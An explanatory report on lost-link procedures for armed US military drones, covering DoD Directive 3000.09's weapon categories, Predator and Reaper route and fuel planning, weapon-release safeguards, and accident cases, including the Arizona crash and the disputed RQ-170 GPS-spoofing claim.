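# Loss-of-communications rules in DoD Directive 3000.09 and lost-link practice for military drones

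## What is a lost link, and which weapons does the rule concern?

The operator of a military drone may be thousands of miles away. The operator sends commands and receives camera images and instrument readings over a radio or satellite connection called the command link. If that connection stops working for any reason, the drone has a *lost link*.

Suppose an armed drone loses its link while following a vehicle along a road, before its operator has decided whether to attack. The picture at the ground station freezes, but the aircraft is still flying with its missiles and remaining fuel, and its camera may still have the vehicle in view. Because no further commands can reach the aircraft, someone must have decided beforehand what it will do next.

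That decision has two parts, which are easily confused. The first is whether the aircraft circles, climbs, flies home or comes down in an empty area. The second is whether it may fire on the vehicle, or on anything else, while nobody can tell it to stop. A drone can get one part right and the other wrong, for example by flying home perfectly with software that would let it attack on the way, or by holding its fire but crashing into a hillside.

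A *lost-link procedure* controls how the aircraft flies when the link fails. People load this set of actions in advance, and the aircraft carries them out by itself. For US forces, the main written policy on the aircraft's use of force is Directive 3000.09. Its first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained a sentence barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. Its successor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence.

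### The command link and how it fails

Aviation documents often call the link the "command and control link", or C2, as the National Academies point out. The link has two halves. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) describes an uplink that carries instructions to the aircraft and a downlink that carries the aircraft's status back. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a page for pilots in training, counts the failure of either half as a lost link. Which half fails matters for an armed aircraft, because an operator without the uplink may still be able to watch a target but cannot order an attack or call one off. If the downlink fails instead, a command might still get through, but the operator would be giving it without current information from the aircraft.

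The signal can travel directly or by satellite. A direct radio link runs from an antenna on the ground to one on the aircraft. It needs a mostly clear line of sight, so hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the earth limit its range. A satellite link goes through a relay in orbit, which lets a crew on one continent fly an aircraft over another, but it adds a short delay and more equipment that can break.

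Either kind of link can fail without an attack. A ridge can block the direct signal when a drone descends behind it, a transmitter can overheat, an antenna can fail, or an operator can select the wrong frequency. An adversary can also cut the link by jamming, which drowns out the radio signal with a stronger one. Spoofing, a related kind of attack, replaces the real signal with a false one. The Department of Defense lists human error, malfunctions, communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of weapon system failure. The aircraft's computer detects that valid commands have stopped arriving but often cannot determine why, so a procedure that engineers wrote for a broken antenna will also run when an enemy is jamming the link.

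Losing satellite navigation is a different failure from losing the command link, although one attacker may cause both at once. A receiver on the aircraft works out its position from signals broadcast by the Global Positioning System (GPS) or its foreign counterparts, without relying on an operator or the command link. A drone that loses only its link can therefore still use GPS to fly a stored route. If it loses only GPS, a person can still steer it by looking through its camera. If it loses both, it still has the stored route in memory but has to follow it with its other instruments, which may drift. Spoofed navigation signals are worse in one respect, because the receiver computes a false position and gives no warning, so the aircraft may then carry out its lost-link procedure in the wrong place.

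Lost-link procedures vary with the airframe and the operation, according to the FAA's guidance for air traffic controllers, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. Under that guidance, a procedure includes at least a route, points at which the aircraft will orbit, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a 2012 project with the research organization MITRE, treated the variety of procedures as a problem because controllers could not easily predict what an aircraft out of contact would do. Both documents concern shared airspace and do not cover weapons. Directive 3000.09 focuses on weapons, and neither edition prescribes a route, an altitude or an orbit for a drone with a lost link. Those come from the design of the aircraft and the rules of the service that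 flies it.

### What Directive 3000.09 is and whom it binds

A directive is an internal Pentagon order. The Department of Defense's *DoDD Standards* reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. A directive may set policy, assign responsibility and delegate authority, but the standards bar it from containing procedures. Because it is not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

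Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first edition of Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. Paul Scharre had led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), his annotated copy of the later text. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", roughly the use of force against people or things that nobody meant to attack. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had urged the department that summer to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions. In May 2017 the Department of Defense updated office titles and references but did not change the policy. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the present edition, which took effect on January 25, 2023. A 2026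 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the text, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The directive covers weapons from design and purchase through testing to use in the field, and it applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, unguided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser- and wire-guided weapons. An unarmed surveillance drone that loses its link is therefore outside the directive. Armed drones are covered, since the 2023 text expressly includes remotely operated armed platforms. However, a missile that the operator steers onto its target with a laser may fall outside the directive even when the drone that launched it is covered.

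The directive also applies only to the Defense Department, including the military departments, combatant commands and defense agencies. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs directives under the department's newer name, limits them to the department's own components and requires any direction to the public or other agencies to go through the Code of Federal Regulations. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that the directive therefore does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, although the CIA has played an active part in the use of armed drones. Whether the directive covers a drone that loses its link can thus depend on which agency is conducting the operation.

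### Who selects the target

Within that scope, a weapon's category depends on *target selection*, which the 2023 glossary defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The machine's flying ability and its share of the aiming do not determine the category.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer itself to the target in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that waits in the air and then destroys itself in the attack. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted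 its earlier versions until the final dive, but its terminal guidance could pursue a selected target even after the data connection was lost. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore complete an attack without a link, provided that a person chose the target first. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers switch on after launch. Their operators rely on tactics and timing to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view.

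An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security it "arguably" meets the Pentagon's definition. The case for that reading is fairly strong, because the person who launches a Harpy chooses only the type of target, and the drone selects the particular radar.

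An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in roughly these terms, with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, and Just Security concludes that a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. A weapon's category can therefore depend on a setting or a standing order as well as on its hardware. Supervising a drone from a distance requires a link. If the link fails and nothing in the design makes the drone stop, it becomes an autonomous weapon without a supervisor.

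All of this depends on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense says it means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An order to attack any tank in the valley therefore does not count as an operator's selection. The definition is harder to apply to a scenario described in Just Security, in which a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one under the original selection.

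The drone was tracking the vehicle on the road, which a machine may do on its own, but nobody had selected the vehicle for engagement. If the software fired after the link failed, it would be selecting the target itself, and the drone would be acting as an autonomous weapon. If the operator had selected the vehicle and launched a homing missile a second before the failure, the missile would have been completing an attack that a person had chosen.

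A weapon's category also determines how much scrutiny it receives. *Senior review* is approval by three top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In the 2023 edition, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Laboratory work and early experiments do not require senior review, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. It is hard to establish how often these reviews have taken place. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, and an official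 who declined in 2023 to discuss individual systems.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from review by the three officials. They include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or remotely piloted vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The most important exemption for armed drones covers semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which go through ordinary procurement instead. In the 2012 edition, the sentence on lost communications is in the same paragraph that exempted semi-autonomous weapons.

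## What do Predator and Reaper aircraft do when the link fails?

When an MQ-1 Predator or the larger MQ-9 Reaper loses its link, its response depends mainly on a route that the pilot stores in the onboard computer and has to keep up to date during the flight. Both are armed, propeller-driven drones that US Air Force crews fly from a ground control station, which crews commonly call a cockpit. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator in the next seat works the cameras and the laser. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 and still flies the Reaper.

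### Two crews and two kinds of link

In the traditional arrangement, two crews share each flight. A launch and recovery crew near the airfield launches the aircraft over a direct radio link, then hands it to a distant mission crew, who fly it by satellite. At the end of the mission, the airfield crew takes the aircraft back and lands it. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) puts the typical range of direct radio at 70 nautical miles, or about 80 miles. The airfield crew's ground station may also lack satellite equipment. If the satellite link fails while the aircraft is hundreds of miles away, the airfield crew cannot help until it comes closer.

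A Reaper flight in December 2024 followed this pattern. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, a crew in the European area launched the aircraft and, shortly after takeoff, handed control to a crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. The Reaper belonged to a wing in Nevada. Task & Purpose reported that Whiteman's squadron had been flying Reapers since 2011, but no Reaper had visited the base until an open house in July 2024.

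These aircraft can stay up for longer than a working shift, so crews also change in mid-flight. The Air Force replaces one person at a time so that somebody is always watching the aircraft, and the incoming crew's briefing has to cover the lost-link procedure. The new pilot starts with a route that someone else stored. In September 2017 a Predator lost its link within a minute of a new crew sitting down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss. The crew had almost no time to change anything.

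Direct radio can also fail, and at a worse moment. Controllers lost the signal to a Reaper during a landing attempt in May 2017, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018).

### Who stores the route, and when it goes out of date

The Air Force calls the lost-link procedure on these aircraft the "emergency mission". Crews plan it before the flight, along with fuel and diversion airfields, and the mission pilot enters it. The pilot must route it around bad weather, enemy threats, high ground and restricted airspace, and update it as those change. The crew checks its status at least once an hour, together with the fuel, engine and datalink.

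A stored route can go out of date as the aircraft flies it. Suppose a Reaper is flying home along ten waypoints and has passed the first six. If those six are still in memory when the link fails, the aircraft may turn back toward the first one, wasting fuel. U.S. Air Force pilots returning from beyond direct radio range therefore have to delete each waypoint as they pass it, until the whole remaining route lies within range of the recovery crew. This step is easy to miss. In March 2016, a Predator crew discussing the right speed for a climb forgot to update their waypoint and flew past it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017).

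Near the ground, an outdated route can also steer the aircraft into a hillside. For flights at or below 5,000 feet, U.S. Air Force crews must keep at least one nautical mile from any terrain that rises to within 1,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude. When manoeuvring, they must add room for the turn the aircraft would make if it lost its link, and for wind drift during that turn. They place the start point of the lost-link procedure accordingly and keep moving it as they fly. The extra room is unnecessary when the aircraft is following a planned route and the lost-link procedure is current, because the aircraft would continue along the same path. Pilots of the extended-range Reaper must allow even more distance because it climbs slowly and turns wide when its external tanks are full.

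### From the failure to the recovery

The aircraft starts its lost-link procedure when commands stop reaching it, so losing only the downlink may not trigger the procedure, and the crew may not know whether they are still flying the aircraft. In one Predator accident, U.S. Air Force investigators found that the launch and recovery crew had lost usable data from the aircraft, but it kept responding to their commands and never began the procedure. The March 2016 crew also stopped receiving data and wrongly concluded that their Predator was flying its stored route. The uplink had come back and the aircraft was following their controls, but U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that nothing in the cockpit made this reasonably clear.

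The published Reaper procedures don't specify how long the aircraft waits before it acts, and they leave the flight profile to a separate technical manual. Some delay would make sense, because satellite links drop out briefly and recover, and a drone that turned for home at every interruption would keep losing sight of whatever it was watching. Too long a delay, though, would leave the drone flying on with nobody steering.

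The Reaper reacts differently if the link fails during a landing, when there is no time for a long wait and a turn toward a distant waypoint would be dangerous. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, one Reaper that lost its uplink at touchdown carried out a go-around, the standard manoeuvre for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The uplink returned within seconds, but the aircraft stalled and crashed before the pilot responded correctly.

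If the link fails away from the runway, the aircraft flies to the start point and then follows the stored waypoints. Local rules can set the altitude it goes to first, which makes it easier to keep other traffic clear. Before a Reaper joins other aircraft in air-to-air training, everyone involved must receive a briefing on its lost-link procedure.

Controllers on the ground also need to know when a link fails, partly because a drone with no pilot aboard cannot meet the rule that pilots see and avoid one another (FAA, 2013). The signal usually comes from the transponder, a radio that answers radar with a four-digit code. In October 2016 the FAA reserved code 7400 for unmanned aircraft with a lost link. Some transponders switch to it automatically, while other aircraft, including the Global Hawk surveillance drone, continued to send 7600, an older code that pilots use for radio failure. A controller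 who sees 7400 looks up that aircraft's lost-link procedure and coordinates with others so the aircraft can follow it. If the aircraft strays from its programmed route, the controller applies the emergency rules. In April 2017 the FAA moved these instructions into its permanent order for controllers, FAA Order 7110.65W. The United Kingdom has introduced the same code, but the International Civil Aviation Organization has not yet adopted it worldwide, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*.

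Meanwhile the crew tries to restore the link. They work through an emergency checklist, call in maintenance staff and may switch control from one seat's equipment to the other's, as the March 2016 crew did. The crew of the Predator that vanished in September 2017 also asked radar controllers and a nearby fighter to look for it at its last known position and along its stored route, but they did not find it. The stored route was the only indication of where the aircraft would have gone if it was still working.

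If the satellite link stays down, the aircraft has to reach a crew that can control it by direct radio. In one such handover, the mission crew of a Reaper with a failed generator programmed a route to an emergency recovery crew, then deliberately cut the satellite link to save battery power. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the recovery crew established its own uplink and took control, but by then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, so the crew ditched the aircraft in the mountains.

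When storing the route, the pilot therefore chooses whether the aircraft will fly home. The pilot can have it circle somewhere instead, which is sometimes the wrong decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper crew with a failing battery who set their aircraft to loiter over water near a US vessel shortly before they lost contact. Investigators concluded that, at any point before the battery died, the crew could have saved the aircraft by setting the lost-link procedure to return it to the launch and recovery site.

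The procedure also depends on the aircraft still being able to fly and its computer running the procedure. U.S. Air Force investigators found that an engine fire had left one Predator unable to follow its lost-link route. In August 2017, another Predator did not attempt its route, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019).

### How fuel limits the wait

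An aircraft that circles in the hope of a restored link is spending the fuel it needs to get home. The longest possible loiter is the fuel remaining when the link fails, minus the fuel for the flight to base, minus a reserve for the landing. Measured in hours:

*longest loiter = fuel remaining − flight to base − reserve*

A Reaper that loses its link two hours' flight from its base, with six hours of fuel left, can loiter for at most three hours if the crew wants it to arrive with one hour in reserve. If the link fails an hour later at the same place, the aircraft can loiter for at most two hours, because the flight home takes just as long.

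| Fuel when the link fails | Needed for flight and reserve | Longest loiter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 5 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | None |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | None, and it arrives with empty tanks |

Greater distance from base also shortens the time the aircraft can loiter. If it has five hours of fuel but has followed its target to a point three hours from base, it can loiter for one hour instead of two.

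These figures are invented and assume a constant rate of fuel burn. For comparison, a basic Reaper can fly for more than 12 hours with weapons and more than 20 without them, according to The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper Replacement Requirements Stress A Drone Cheap Enough To Risk Losing*. Air Force rules set the reserve by weight, normally at least 400 pounds of fuel at the start of the final approach, or 500 pounds for an aircraft with external tanks. Before the flight, crews also work out a "bingo" figure, the least fuel that will get the aircraft home with that reserve, and they may not deliberately fly past it. In the example, bingo is three hours of fuel. A crew that respects it will have enough fuel for a lost-link return, provided that the stored route follows the path home that they planned for.

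A stored loiter time could defeat that precaution. If a pilot set a three-hour loiter early in the flight and never shortened it, and the link failed with four hours of fuel left, the aircraft would circle for three hours and then start a two-hour journey with one hour of fuel.

Bad weather reduces the margin further. When a Reaper has no alternate airfield and the cloud is below 3,000 feet or visibility is under three miles, U.S. Air Force crews generally have to carry enough extra fuel to hold over the destination for two hours. That would raise the reserve in the example from one hour to three and cut the longest loiter from three hours to one. If the forecast falls below a stricter limit after takeoff and the crew cannot change the landing time, the required holding fuel rises to four hours. The aircraft in the example would then be an hour short of fuel even if it did not loiter.

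Where the aircraft waits also matters. Circling where the link failed keeps the target in view and suits a short outage. If the satellite equipment is permanently broken, the same three hours are better spent near the base, where the recovery crew can reach the aircraft by direct radio.

### What happens to the weapons

Weapon release is separate from the lost-link procedure and requires people in the cockpit. U.S. Air Force crews must positively identify the target before releasing a weapon. Until they intend to release, they must keep an aircraft carrying live weapons two switch positions away from release, with both the master arm switch and the trigger off. The pilot announces every change to the master arm switch so the sensor operator knows when the weapons are armed.

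The master arm switch and the trigger are both on the ground, so the command to launch has to travel over the link. If the link fails while a Reaper is following a vehicle with its master arm switch off, the aircraft is missing both commands needed to launch. During a series of attacks, the rules allow the pilot to leave the master arm switch on between passes, so if the link failed then, only the trigger command would be missing. The published procedures do not state whether the aircraft makes its own weapons safe after losing the link.

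If only the downlink has failed, a trigger command might still reach the aircraft. The requirement to identify the target, rather than the loss of contact itself, should stop the crew from sending one.

The link can also fail after the aircraft has fired a missile. The Predator could carry two laser-guided Hellfire missiles, and the Reaper carries Hellfires and guided bombs. A laser-guided Hellfire steers toward laser light reflecting off the target. The laser is often in the drone's own camera turret, and the sensor operator keeps it pointed at the target until the missile hits. If the link fails in the last seconds before impact, the crew can no longer move the laser spot to follow a vehicle or to steer the missile away from someone who has walked into view.

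What happens next depends on the laser:

- If it stays on and the turret keeps tracking the vehicle by itself, the missile may still hit.
- If it stays on but the spot slips off the vehicle, the missile will follow the spot to wherever it now falls.
- If it goes out, the missile has nothing to home on and could land well away from the target.

The Air Force's published Reaper procedures do not settle which of these to expect, but they include a warning that a momentary interruption, or "link hit," can switch the laser from its training mode to its operational one. Crews must therefore keep watching the laser's status during practice attacks. If they notice an interruption, they must make the laser safe and then restore the setting they want.

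The result would differ if someone else were holding the laser spot on the target. Predators could mark targets for other aircraft, a practice called "buddy lasing", and other aircraft can do the same for a drone. If the drone loses its link, its missile can still home on the other aircraft's laser, and that laser's operator can still move the spot. The Reaper's inertially aided bombs do not need a laser. They head for coordinates that the crew entered before release, so they stay on course if the link fails, but nobody can redirect them.

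Unfired weapons stay on the aircraft as it flies its stored route. A Predator was carrying a Hellfire when it lost its return link over Afghanistan in July 2011 and disappeared, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* on that flight. When an armed Reaper returns, a ground crew has to disarm it before it taxis in.

### Automatic landing and training against jamming

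The largest recent change to the Reaper's control chain is automatic takeoff and landing, which the U.S. Air Force was introducing in stages in 2023. The aircraft's own system flies the approach, so the distant mission crew can land it by satellite without handing it to a crew at the airfield. Commanders may authorize a Reaper with a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, to land this way in zero visibility. In an emergency, the aircraft can also divert to an airfield that has no recovery crew, if the Air Force already has an agreement with the airfield's operators.

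This makes a Reaper less dependent on direct radio when its satellite link is working, but it helps much less once that link is lost. The rules describe automatic landing as something a crew does over a direct or satellite connection. Even when mission crews plan to land automatically, the rules still require them to bring the lost-link route back within direct radio range. In 2023, a lost-link flight was therefore still expected to end with a person on the ground regaining control.

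More recent public evidence of change concerns training. In February 2026, Reaper crews took part in Sentry South 26-2, an exercise in Mississippi that *MQ-9 Reaper* (Strait, 2026) described as preparation for major combat in a "contested or degraded" environment. The scenarios included simulated jamming of communications, degraded GPS and radar-guided missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys MQ-9 Reaper Drone to Test Operations*, and the crews practised keeping control of the aircraft under electronic attack. This practice may help a crew keep a link or recover it sooner, but it is not evidence that the aircraft can do more by itself once the link has failed.

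The War Zone reports that the requirements for the Reaper's eventual replacement stress a price low enough to risk losing the aircraft. The Predator that disappeared in September 2017 cost an estimated $4.09 million. A cheaper drone would make such a loss easier to bear, but it would still need a procedure to follow from when it loses its link until it lands or crashes.

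## What has gone wrong when drones lost their links?

Failed lost-link procedures are much easier to find in public records than successful ones, which rarely make the news. A border-patrol drone that crashed in Arizona in 2006 had previously lost its link several times and flown itself back to the airfield. In some of those cases, air traffic controllers in New Mexico learned only from its pilot that it had returned safely, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

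### How often lost links figure in crashes

The main public count of military drone crashes comes from a Washington Post investigation of more than 50,000 pages of military records. It found 418 major crashes of large US military drones between September 11, 2001 and the end of 2013, according to AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014). Of these, 194 were "Class A" accidents, which destroyed the drone or did more than $2 million in damage. Gizmodo's *Our Drones Are Crashing at an Alarming Rate* quotes the Post's finding that links "were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes". If the worst crashes are the Class A accidents, at least 49 of them involved a disrupted or lost link.

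The figure leaves out every flight that lost its link and returned safely, so it cannot show how likely a lost link is to end in a crash. It also counts crashes caused by a lost link together with crashes in which the aircraft was already failing and its radio failed too. The Arizona crash shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

### An outdated route over Arizona

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B, the type that the Air Force flies as the Reaper, was watching the border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The investigators' accounts mention no weapons. At about 3:30 a.m. the pilot's console froze, and he switched control to the camera operator's console without using the checklist. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the middle position of one lever on that console locked the iris when the console was controlling the camera, but cut off the fuel when it was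 controlling the aircraft.

The engine stopped within seconds. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, so he and a technician cut the link by shutting down the ground transmitter, to make the aircraft start its lost-link procedure.

The lost-link procedure started, but it called for a climb and the aircraft had no engine power. To save its battery, the aircraft switched off its transponder and its backup satellite link, which the automatic engine restart needed to work. The aircraft glided too low for the ground antenna to reach it and hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor whom CBP required to be in the control station.

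The investigators also found faults in the stored route that could have caused trouble even if the engine had been working. The procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the recordings show that the pilot who set up the flight had stored an initial altitude of 9,000 feet. The FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, in airspace closed to most other traffic. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP explains that a pilot entered an altitude that was correct for takeoff but did not raise it when the aircraft moved into an area that needed a higher one. At the lower setting, an aircraft that lost its link could descend out of its protected airspace, and the crew would have less chance of reaching it by direct radio.

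The route also had weaknesses. A contractor chose the waypoints using a satellite-imagery website, where some of the pictures were one to three years old, and CBP checked the waypoints on the same website. Neither used anything else to confirm that the waypoints avoided populated areas. The waypoints formed a loop, and the aircraft could not land by itself. If the link never came back, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along the loop. The NTSB recommended that CBP designate a safe zone where its drones could crash.

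CBP had also changed the route without telling the controllers, so they expected the aircraft to return to its airfield as it had after earlier lost links. A supervisor waited about 45 minutes for word that it had landed. For nearly three hours, the controllers responsible for that airspace did not know where the aircraft was.

### Aircraft that did not turn for home

In other cases the aircraft did not follow its lost-link procedure. On August 2, 2010, Navy operators in Maryland lost their link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. It was programmed to return to base, but it veered northwest, away from the base, according to FlightGlobal. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city.

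The operators regained control of the helicopter after about half an hour by switching to another ground station. IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone* reported that the Navy nearly needed fighters to intercept it. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a user's action had contributed. The aircraft was "apparently unarmed", according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011).

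An Army Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, strayed much farther. Soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, lost contact with it on January 31, 2017, almost immediately after launching it on a training flight. Its software should have been able to bring it back to the launch site, according to *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), a report that DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, republished. The Army searched, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably broken up in a crash nearby. Nine days after the loss, a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver, 623 miles away and missing a wing.

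A Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, so this one must have averaged at least 69 miles per hour and stayed in the air for much of that time. Reports of the flight mention no weapons. A base spokeswoman told KJZZ (2017) that the Army would investigate both the lost link and the flight to Colorado, but early coverage gave no cause for either. Scharre, who had led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, said in The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) that a soldier who got lost on the base would not keep walking until he reached Colorado.

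Four Predators armed with Hellfire missiles also vanished over Afghanistan between 2008 and 2011, according to The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* (2014). In the first case, in July 2008, a power failure at a base in New Mexico cut the links to three Predators. Crews regained two of them after restoring power. The third had a stored route back to base but never arrived, and investigators could only guess that it had flown into dangerous weather. If they were right, the lost-link procedure may have worked as programmed and taken the aircraft into that weather.

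The other three may have had no chance to follow a route. In May 2009, a Predator lost its return link in clear skies, and its transponder signal disappeared three minutes later. One sergeant suggested that someone might have hijacked the satellite connection, but investigators found no evidence of hacking. Lightning apparently struck another Predator in June 2011. The fourth disappeared that July in clear weather with 138 gallons of fuel left. It was the third Predator to crash near Jalalabad in five weeks, and all three lost their satellite links and did not fly their stored routes.

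A sudden loss of all electrical power could explain why a drone's link and transponder failed together. It would also have stopped the computer that was meant to fly the aircraft home, so a better route would not have helped. Investigators had no wreckage, so they could not confirm this.

On September 13, 2009, the US Air Force shot down a Reaper after its operators lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone was armed and kept flying toward Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which drew on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents. After repeated attempts to regain control, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, whose missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The Reaper's controller regained the link at the last moment and steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside.

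Security Management's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* does not give the route the crew had stored, so it is unclear whether the lost-link procedure failed to start or sent the aircraft the wrong way. In the article, an Air Force spokesman declined to speculate about the cause and said there would be an investigation.

### Flying home by a false position

Even a current route that starts on time depends on the aircraft knowing where it is. Each waypoint is a set of coordinates. The autopilot compares them with the position that its navigation system reports and steers to close the gap. If the reported position is wrong by a constant amount, the aircraft misses the waypoint by the same amount in the opposite direction:

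*true end point = stored waypoint − position error*

If false GPS signals make a drone's reported position 50 miles east of its true position, the drone will fly until the reported position matches its home base, which will leave it 50 miles west of the base. The autopilot will register a successful return. An operator with a working link might notice that the camera was showing the wrong landscape, but nobody can correct the error while the link is down.

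An aircraft that loses GPS can fall back on inertial instruments, which estimate its position by adding up its movements from a known starting point. If the estimate drifted by one mile an hour, a drone three hours from home would arrive about three miles off course. That would matter little to a recovery crew with a radio range of 80 miles, but it could cause a crash on a route between mountains. Inertial instruments also offer some protection against spoofing, because a sudden jump in the GPS position won't match their estimate, though a false signal that drifts slowly is harder to detect.

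Iran claimed to have captured an American drone by falsifying its position. The RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy, unarmed surveillance drone, came down in Iran around the start of December 2011. US officials said it was on a CIA mission (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*), and the NATO-led force in Afghanistan said its operators had lost control of it while it was flying over western Afghanistan. Iranian officials said it came down nearly 140 miles inside Iran (Shane and Sanger, 2011, *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort*).

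An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had made the drone "land on its own where we wanted it to" without breaking into its control signals (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*). In the formula, this would mean that Iran chose a position error that moved the drone's destination onto Iranian soil.

The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) objected that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure was to orbit until the link came back, not to land. False GPS signals could therefore explain why it circled in the wrong place, but not why it landed nearly intact. To land, it would also have needed an unobstructed site that closely matched the runway at its real base in heading and elevation.

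A senior US official told Fox News that the claim that Iran had captured the drone by spoofing its GPS was "ludicrous". US officials blamed a malfunction, though The Christian Science Monitor noted that they had not explained how Iran got the aircraft in one piece. Experts interviewed for the newspaper's article *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* doubted that Iran had the skill, but thought none of the technical hurdles impossible to overcome. The spoofing account remains unproven, but spoofing is a real danger for any drone that relies on GPS to find its way home.

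### Why the way home can be dangerous

The Arizona drone's programming exemplifies a default designed for uncontested airspace. When a Predator B of that kind lost its link, it normally turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles from where the procedure had begun and went on to its loop. It skipped the first climb if it was already near or above its lost-link altitude.

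Over Arizona, height gave the ground antenna a clearer line of sight to the aircraft, and a fixed route let controllers keep other traffic away if they knew the route. The transponder showed them where the aircraft was.

Near enemy air defences, a drone's lost-link steps can help the enemy. Climbing makes the drone easier to detect on radar. Flying in a loop brings it back past the same places, which gives a missile crew that misses one chance another. A transponder that is still replying gives away the drone's position. The shortest way home may also cross a missile battery that the operators avoided on the way out. If a launcher moves after the link fails, the operators cannot send the drone a new route around it.

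Jamming makes the choice even harder. If a drone waits where its link failed, it may circle inside the jammed area, where it is unlikely to receive its crew's commands. If it flies out, it may recover the link but lose sight of its target or pass over other defences. Where a drone can safely crash also depends on who controls the ground. In hostile territory, an enemy could easily collect the wreck from empty desert like that the NTSB wanted for a border drone.

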